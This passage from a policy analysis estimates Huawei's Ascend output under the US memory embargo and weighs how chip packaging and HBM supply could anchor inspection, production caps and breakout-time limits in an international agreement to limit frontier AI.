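| 910C | stockpile and other foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 750,000 with HBM and another 750,000 without it. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them at large scale. They may still be right about its limits. But each 950PR, the chip without HBM, has about half the computing speed of an Nvidia H100, so these chips provide over 40% of the computing power that Huawei will add this year.

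Huawei's next Ascend chip will make HBM scarcer. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027, will have 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. That is three times the memory of the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT, which Epoch AI assumes Huawei is making this year. The same supply of HBM would therefore be enough for only a third as many chips.

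Eight of the largest standard HBM3E stacks would provide 288 gigabytes, but each would have to run at 98% of the fastest speed Tom's Hardware gives for that generation. CXMT's samples were closer to HBM3, so Huawei may need more stacks, foreign memory or a different design. Huawei has its own design, with twice the data-pin density of the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). More pins would allow each one to run more slowly, but Huawei would still need someone to make the stacks in volume.

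### How far Huawei trails Nvidia

Epoch AI compares Huawei and Nvidia in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. It estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million will equal 23 million. By this measure, Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges.

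That comparison includes the stockpile, other foreign HBM and the 950PR. To find out what Huawei could sustain without them, Epoch AI also models chips that use only Chinese HBM:

1. It starts with SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers a month CXMT uses for HBM. The figure is 5,000 for late 2025, 30,000 for 2026, 55,000 for 2027 and 100,000 for 2028.
2. It treats these as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip.
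3. It gives Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. It adds the output of XMC, a smaller maker, at a tenth of CXMT's.
4. It subtracts the memory lost to poor yields, divides the rest by the memory on each Ascend, and converts the chips into H100-equivalents.

The second step assumes that CXMT adds capacity steadily and that each wafer takes five months. Epoch AI says these two assumptions together reduce its 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Twelve months at 30,000 wafers a month would be 360,000 wafers, but under these assumptions only about 100,000 become finished chips in 2026.

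The model estimates Nvidia's HBM supply by multiplying world production by the company's share, assumed to be 52% in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028. It then splits Nvidia's lead over Huawei into two factors: the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power each gets per gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
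| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Between 2026 and 2028, Huawei's memory disadvantage shrinks to less than a sixth of its original size, but its total disadvantage only halves because Nvidia's chips improve so much faster. By 2028 weaker chips hold Huawei back almost as much as memory does, and will hold it back more if the trends continue. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't get EUV machines, so its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Rubin.

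Epoch AI also tests what would happen if Huawei obtained ten times as much foreign HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers. Huawei would then have about as much usable HBM as Nvidia, but its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

But computing power per gigabyte is partly a design choice. Early reports put the memory of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra at a terabyte, and later ones put it as low as 192 gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes 256. If Nvidia used 512, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only half as many chips, and Nvidia's lead over Huawei in 2028 would fall from about 100 times to 50. Huawei could likewise put less memory on each Ascend and make more of them, until it ran out of logic dies. The comparison also uses peak speeds, and Epoch AI thinks the real gap in 2026 is wider because Huawei's software is less mature.

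Under the same model, Chinese HBM alone would support just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028, slightly more than Huawei will produce in 2026 from all its sources. The embargo will therefore probably hold Huawei below its 2026 output until about 2028, but it could keep Huawei far behind Nvidia into the 2030s. In a deliberately optimistic case for 2030, Chinese makers use 600,000 wafers a month for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

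### Chinese packaging capacity

An embargo on packaging services would probably hurt China less than the one on memory. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and Epoch AI regards packaging as one of China's relative strengths. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that JCET and Tongfu were also building lines to stack CXMT's memory dies, work that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron do themselves. CXMT was setting up packaging subsidiaries in Shanghai. A control aimed only at CXMT would therefore miss some of the companies that turn its wafers into HBM.

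Chinese companies can still import most of the machines that align, bond and inspect stacked dies, because US controls mainly cover equipment that etches the vertical connections or fills them with metal. Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, earned about 27% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal, but it is consistent with rapid expansion in China. China is also developing replacements, and the equipment maker Naura presented its own bonding machine in March 2026.

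None of these accounts measures Chinese capacity in wafers per month, so they don't allow a direct comparison with TSMC's. Epoch AI's model assumes that HBM will limit Ascend output through 2028. If packaging or logic turns out to be scarcer, Huawei will make fewer chips than the model predicts.

Quality may be a bigger problem than capacity. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80% for Huawei, compared with 95–99% for TSMC's CoWoS-S, and every failed package wastes scarce memory. Huawei's plans will make packaging harder. The company wants the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be four times as fast as the 950, but the manufacturing process will probably fit only 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, but not in an Ascend until 2030.

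### Whether the embargo buys useful years

Patel and colleagues exaggerate the effect of the embargo when they argue that it has already kept China from making millions of chips. They calculate that Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the logic dies that Chinese fabs could produce, compared with about 300,000 using Chinese HBM. But 5 million chips would need 40 million HBM stacks, about three times the whole stockpile, and memory makers were sold out in 2026 even without Chinese demand. Chinese fabs would also have had to stop making other advanced chips.

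China's behaviour is better evidence that the embargo hurts. In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. It may have chosen the request it thought most likely to succeed, but it is unlikely to have asked for something Chinese companies could easily replace. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Huawei was telling some clients to find their own HBM. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers had also raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose. Memory became more expensive everywhere that year, so the embargo explains only part of the increase.

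The argument against the embargo is that it gives CXMT customers it couldn't otherwise win. Chinese chip designers that could buy freely from SK Hynix would have little reason to accept slower, more expensive memory. Reuters' sources say CXMT is going ahead despite its poor yields because those designers can't get enough HBM elsewhere. Their orders fund production, which gives CXMT the experience it needs to improve.

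The same pressure affects the rest of the industry. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, is working closely with Huawei to design future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*. If the two companies build models and chips to suit each other, DeepSeek might keep using Huawei's chips even after the United States lifted its controls.

But China was trying to make its own HBM before the embargo. CXMT was producing HBM2 in 2024 and may have started work on HBM3E the same year. A state investment fund launched in May 2024 put $2 billion into the company. The embargo probably made CXMT's work more urgent and more profitable, but the work wouldn't stop if the embargo ended.

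The record doesn't clearly show that CXMT sped up, either. In December 2024 Wang estimated that the company was six to eight years behind the leaders, then cut the estimate to three or four years a few months later. CXMT can't have gained three years in a few months, so the change mostly reflects new information about its plans. In January 2024 SemiAnalysis had expected CXMT's HBM3E as early as mid-2025. It arrived more than a year after that, though still earlier than CXMT's own reported plan.

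The United States has tried to answer the self-supply objection by selling China finished chips. AI Frontiers explains that the decision to allow H200 sales was based partly on the idea that Chinese companies with access to American chips won't want inferior Chinese ones. Huawei would then have fewer customers and CXMT fewer orders. But the sales also give Chinese developers more computing power now, so the policy makes sense only if slowing China's chip industry matters more than limiting what its AI companies can do in the meantime.

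How long the embargo holds also depends on whether CXMT can get the machines it needs to make memory. Wang estimated in 2025 that CXMT had stockpiled enough equipment to last through 2026 or 2027. In February 2026 CXMT was still not on the US Entity List. Being listed would have made American equipment much harder for it to buy. AI Frontiers attributes CXMT's absence from the list largely to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker that earns 45% of its revenue in China. If CXMT can keep buying machines, it could plausibly reach the 100,000 HBM wafers a month that Epoch AI assumes for 2028. If its stockpile runs out first, Huawei could remain short of HBM for longer than the model predicts.

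## Choosing what an international agreement should rest on

The United States imposed its memory embargo without China's consent, but an international agreement to limit AI would need the consent of the countries it restrains, and negotiating it could take years. Critics object that AI changes too fast for such a slow process. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

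Under the EU's AI Act, for example, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the computing power used for the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows 16-fold in two years. Officials can update the threshold, but the Act has no formula for raising it automatically.

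Lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by not naming specific technologies. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, cites research questioning whether technology outpaces law, since the AI Act and the EU's data-protection law are both technology neutral. This approach helps less with a treaty between rivals, because their inspectors need something physical to check.

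### Fast software and slow factories

Supporters of hardware-based agreements reply that factories change much more slowly than AI models. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developing the most capable AI takes very large numbers of accelerators.
2. Only a few suppliers make the parts, and inspectors can find them.
3. Existing suppliers need years to expand, and new ones need years to enter.
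4. A rule tied to these parts will therefore stay meaningful for years, however fast the models change.

A dangerous training run still takes many accelerators, but the number needed is falling. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that reaching a given level of capability takes about a third as many operations each year as it did the year before. At that rate, if a dangerous training run takes 100,000 accelerators today, it would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. The chips also don't all have to be in one place. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds.

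The small number of suppliers is the best-supported premise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares AI chips with the goods that nuclear exporters control because they have both civilian and military uses. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

The claim that expansion is slow is strong for lithography and fabs, since even an experienced chipmaker takes three to five years to bring a new fab to full output. It is weaker for memory, because DRAM makers can move wafers to HBM within a year, and CXMT went from mass-producing HBM2 to making small quantities of HBM3E in about two years. It is weakest for packaging, where TSMC was on course to expand CoWoS by 86% in 2026 while other companies were entering.

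How long supply has to stay concentrated depends on what the agreement needs. Many proposals would eventually use meters built into the chips to record how much computing they do. Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, inspectors would have to rely mainly on knowing where the chips are. Fabs and EUV machines may well stay concentrated for those five and a half to eight years, but it isn't safe to assume that packaging will.

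### What inspectors could do with packaging and memory

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Six would track chip production, but only two would cap it. The uses below can all work without a shortage, although a shortage can change how much protection a rule gives.

| Use | How many suppliers must take part | What a shortage adds |
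|---|---|---|
| Count and track every accelerator | all significant packaging plants | nothing |
| Report HBM sales | all significant HBM makers | nothing |
| Cap output | all significant producers of the capped part | fewer idle lines for a party that leaves |
| Halt production | every producer that could fill the gap | a longer wait before output recovers elsewhere |

Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors follow each new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. They would also prohibit transfers outside the agreement by default. They think this is feasible because the supply chain is so concentrated.

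Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote similar duties into a draft treaty. The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely. A technical body would monitor HBM and logic fabs, testing, packaging and assembly. They cite as a precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of a missile plant and weigh or X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Chips are harder to identify from the outside, so inspectors at a packaging plant would need to see what goes into each package.

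Reports of HBM sales would give them a way to check the plant's own count. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a global registry to which chipmakers, fabs and semiconductor suppliers would report production and sales, with regular and surprise audits. If HBM makers reported to it, inspectors could compare their deliveries with the packaging plant's records:

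stacks delivered = stacks in working packages + stacks scrapped + increase in stock

Suppose a plant receives 8 million HBM stacks and puts eight in each package, for a million packages in total. If 97% work but the plant reports 95%, it can hide 20,000 accelerators while its reported use of stacks still matches the number it received. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia's 2026 output averages about four H100-equivalents per accelerator, so the hidden accelerators would amount to about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty would forbid clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would therefore have to count the scrapped packages too.

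The HBM balance does not count accelerators that contain no HBM. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large HBM capacity, among other features. HBM capacity was a reasonable guide in 2025, but about half of the AI chips Huawei is making in 2026 probably use slower memory instead of HBM.

A production cap has a different weakness, which is that it limits output but leaves the production lines in place. The draft treaty would let its governing council cap annual chip production so that no party builds up excess capacity and then withdraws. If TSMC could package only 450,000 wafers a year, its approximate capacity at the end of 2024, it would be using less than a third of the capacity expected at the end of 2026. Whoever controlled the idle lines could more than triple output without building anything. A cap therefore has to cover production lines as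 well, or require owners to dismantle or seal surplus lines.

Scher and colleagues partly address this by restricting chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, but selling the equipment would need the whole council's consent. Chips are useful for a few years, while a factory can keep making them for much longer.

Halting production depends most on reaching every supplier. Under the draft treaty, any plant that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete halt as the last resort and think it feasible because so few plants exist, but packaging plants are becoming less scarce. If only TSMC stopped, other companies could still package about 55,000 wafers a month by TrendForce's mid-2026 figures, more than TSMC could at the end of 2024. Some of their packaging lines can't handle the largest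 designs, but a state that had lost access to TSMC might accept smaller ones.

Some rules depend directly on scarcity, such as the US condition that H200 sales to China must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. IFP, an American think tank, argues that making H200s for China in 2026 would reduce that capacity. A treaty that used the same test to decide who may buy chips would stop restricting sales when the shortage ended.

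### A packaging rule written in late 2024

Suppose that negotiators in December 2024 decide they don't need a limit on new accelerators, because TSMC can package only about 37,500 wafers a month. They expect the shortage to restrict supply as a quota would. The table compares that month with the forecast for December 2026, assuming for simplicity that every package grows from 3.3 reticle fields to 5.5.

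| TSMC's monthly capacity | December 2024 | December 2026 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging wafers | 37,500 | 130,000 | 3.5 |
| Packages | 600,000 | 1,170,000 | 1.95 |
| Total interposer area, in reticle fields | 1.98 million | 6.44 million | 3.25 |

Within two years, the agreement would allow more than three times as much packaged silicon without any party breaking it. Counting the other packaging companies would make the error larger.

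A better forecast would have helped, but not enough. In December 2024, TrendForce relayed a newspaper estimate of 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and negotiators who used it would still have been off by 44%.

They might also have chosen the wrong bottleneck. CNAS, an American research institute, says that electricity for data centres was the most common constraint on AI companies' expansion in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production became the tightest constraint only in 2026 (CNAS, 2026). In 2024, packaging could have limited how many accelerators were made while electricity limited how many a company could use.

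If the same negotiators had instead required TSMC to report every package, the rule would still cover about 70% of the world's capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging in December 2026. The gap would be serious, but they could close it by adding ASE, Amkor and a few others, whereas no such amendment could restore the shortage.

### How long a state needs to break out

Breakout time is how long a party that leaves an agreement needs to build the capacity the agreement forbade. It depends on what the party already has. For example, a state that wants 100,000 accelerators might have stored the logic dies and HBM but have no packaging line.

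The stockpile doesn't have to be large. If 80% of the packages work, as Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, the state has to assemble 125,000 to get 100,000 working ones. At eight HBM stacks per package, that takes a million stacks, less than a tenth of what China bought before the US embargo. It also takes about 6,000 logic wafers, if each wafer holds enough dies for 30 accelerators and 70% of the dies are good.

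The packaging line can be small too. A line that handles 5,000 wafers a month, about 4% of TSMC's expected capacity, could finish the packaging in roughly two to three months, depending on the size of the packages. Most of the breakout time therefore goes into getting the line to work.

| What the state starts with | Main delay | Rough time to the first accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Dies, HBM, a cleanroom and packaging machines | installing the machines and learning the process | up to nine months |
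| Dies, HBM and a cleanroom | seven to nine months for the machines, then installation | 12 to 14 months |
| Dies and HBM | a new packaging plant | about two years |
| No fab and no stored dies | a fab, its EUV machines and a working process | more than five years |

These estimates use the times that experienced companies report. A newcomer would probably be slower at packaging, especially if equipment makers refused to sell to it, but it might accept failure rates that no commercial customer would. The United States has a bigger gap in packaging than in fabs. TSMC makes Blackwell dies in Arizona but packages all of them in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*. No American plant makes or packages HBM. But Intel runs advanced packaging at scale in New Mexico, so the country wouldn't have to learn the process from scratch.

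A stockpile of dies and HBM can thus cut breakout time from more than five years to about one. Inspectors who watch only factories would miss the stockpile, so an agreement that relies on fabs being slow to build also has to count stored parts. Countries would have a reason to build up stocks before the agreement took effect. Sastry and colleagues cite reports from 2023 that China was amassing chipmaking equipment ahead of expected controls.

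Scher and colleagues consider a much stricter alternative, in which governments decommission both the existing chips and the supply chain. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose instead to keep the chips and factories running under inspection, so that the world would not lose the benefits of existing AI.

Whether a year of warning is enough depends on how quickly other states can respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two rival countries stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The trailing country starts six months behind. If it cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. If it cheats after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because it has more computing power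 by then.

A shorter window makes cheating harder to deter. In Gan's example, inspectors deter it only if

average rate of detection per month ≥ 0.383 ÷ window in months

The number 0.383 measures how tempting it is to cheat rather than cooperate. With a 12-month window, the required detection rate is 0.032 a month, which gives a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. Neither country would pay for a rate above 0.056 a month. The required rate rises as the window shrinks, and it reaches that limit when the window is 6.9 months, about 19 months into the pause. Plan A, the proposal that Gan tests, calls for a five-year pause.

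Gan chose the values behind these numbers for illustration, so 19 months isn't a forecast. But the model still supports capping chip production during a pause, because the window shrinks only as computing power grows, and a cap that held computing power constant would keep it from shrinking. Halving the cost of inspection would also extend the workable period, to about 32 months, and inspecting a few packaging plants costs less than inspecting thousands of data centres.

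### Choices for the drafter

A threshold can change on a fixed schedule, as the US transistor limits do, or follow an index. With a schedule, companies know what to expect and no new vote is needed, but the threshold can't adjust to surprises. If negotiators in December 2024 had assumed growth of 60% a year, the minimum rate TSMC had announced, their figure for the end of 2026 would have been 96,000 wafers a month. TSMC's forecast capacity is 35% higher, but a constant threshold would have been much further off.

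An index needs data that TSMC doesn't publish, though a treaty could require the company to supply it. Choosing what to index is harder. If a cap on accelerators rises with world packaging capacity, it stops restraining anything. A limit meant to keep AI below a certain level of capability should fall over time, because developers need fewer operations each year to reach that level. If that number falls by a factor of three each year, the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years.

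Indexing to capacity works better for deciding whom to inspect. Members could agree, for example, that inspectors must cover plants that together have 95% of the world's advanced packaging area. As packaging spread to new companies, the duty to inspect would extend to them, and no one would have to predict who they would be.

The time between reviews should be shorter than the time it takes to add capacity. Packaging machines take at least seven months to arrive, so with reviews every six months, no plant could order machines and start making chips with them between two reviews. At the growth rate forecast for 2026, a capacity figure would be about 27% too low after six months. A review every year or two would be enough for fabs and EUV machines. Members should also have to report orders for packaging machines, because those orders are the earliest firm sign of a new line.

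Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, similarly uses physical lead times to set how much notice a country must give before withdrawing. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice, which would let members leave in time to stay ahead. That notice period is in the shortest third of 86 international agreements that other researchers compared. It is also shorter than the wait for packaging machines, so a country that gave notice before ordering any would be free of the agreement well before it had a new packaging line.

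More broadly, Finke recommends a fixed first period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. However, if the end date is known, companies that expect the agreement to lapse can spend the time preparing for a rapid expansion, and lobbyists know when to press for its end. Frequent reviews of technical figures carry less of this risk if the agreement itself continues by default.

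Using several anchors protects a rule against changes in chip design. The table shows which counts would include three kinds of accelerator.

| Accelerator | CoWoS packages | HBM stacks | Advanced logic dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Rubin | yes | yes | yes |
| A chip with HBM that Intel packages with EMIB | no | yes | yes |
| Huawei's Ascend 950PR | no | probably not | yes, if inspectors have access to its fab |

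The rule should apply to a chip that meets any one of these tests. If a chip had to meet all of them, a designer could escape the rule by changing a single part. Keeping several counts also makes it harder to hide chips, because a cheat has to falsify the records of more than one company. But each additional anchor brings in more companies and governments, any of which could delay the agreement or refuse to sign it.

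Supplier lists should be easy to extend. Scher and colleagues put the definitions of AI chips and production plants in annexes. In November 2025, they wrote in their commentary that most AI chips used TSMC's 5-nanometre processes, which probably only two or three plants could run. A year later, Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving to 3-nanometre wafers. If the treaty itself had named those plants, members would already have had to amend it.

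Governments may hesitate to sign a treaty whose scope can grow without their consent. As a compromise, the treaty could add any plant that meets a technical description, such as one that joins advanced logic dies to other dies above a certain total area, and give the plant's government a short period to object. Inspections could begin in the meantime so that governments couldn't easily delay them by objecting.

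### Objections to relying on packaging

Packaging is spreading beyond TSMC. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028, and Amkor is building a $7 billion packaging campus in Arizona. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the whole supply chain to stay concentrated for some years. That is plausible for EUV machines and fabs but too optimistic for packaging. They also conclude that nobody could currently hide a fab for frontier AI chips. A small packaging line would be much easier to hide because it doesn't need EUV machines. It would still need logic dies and usually HBM, so inspectors might still find it by tracking those parts.

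A production rule also does nothing about chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that about a million chips might still be missing. Satellites can reliably spot data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. Missing chips spread among smaller sites would be very hard to find.

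Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They disagree with people who expect new production to soon make the old stock unimportant. They are right about a secret training run, which doesn't become harder because other people have more chips. But old chips wear out, and counting new ones keeps anyone from secretly replacing them. An agreement would need a declaration of existing chips and a search for undeclared ones when it began, as well as inspections at the packaging plants.

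The most serious objection is that the suppliers' governments may refuse. The draft treaty would start with a council of the United States and China, but most of the crucial plants are elsewhere. TSMC packages its chips in Taiwan, ASML is Dutch, and every HBM stack comes from South Korea, Taiwan or Japan, apart from China's small output. China claims Taiwan, so Washington and Beijing might disagree even about who could admit inspectors to TSMC's plants. As Akimitsu points out, US antitrust law can't reach such suppliers, which leaves export controls and industrial policy.

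These governments would probably find counting the easiest demand to accept, because their companies could keep selling, while a halt would cost those companies a large part of their income. Under Belfield's proposal, only countries with approved AI regulation could import advanced chips. That might persuade buyers to join, but it gives much less incentive to South Korea and Taiwan, which already make the parts. Pressure could also backfire. Ansari describes a game-theoretic study in which excessively strict export controls led the rival country to develop its own technology faster.

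Despite these problems, packaging is the last step at which inspectors can count finished accelerators in a small number of places. Before packaging, the logic dies and HBM are separate parts that could go into different products. Afterwards, the chips go to server makers and then to data centres around the world. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can link many small sites to train one model. They would locate each chip once, by inspection or at the factory, and then monitor it. If Intel does package 3 million TPUs for Google in 2028, inspectors will need to be at Intel as well as TSMC to record those chips before they leave the plant.
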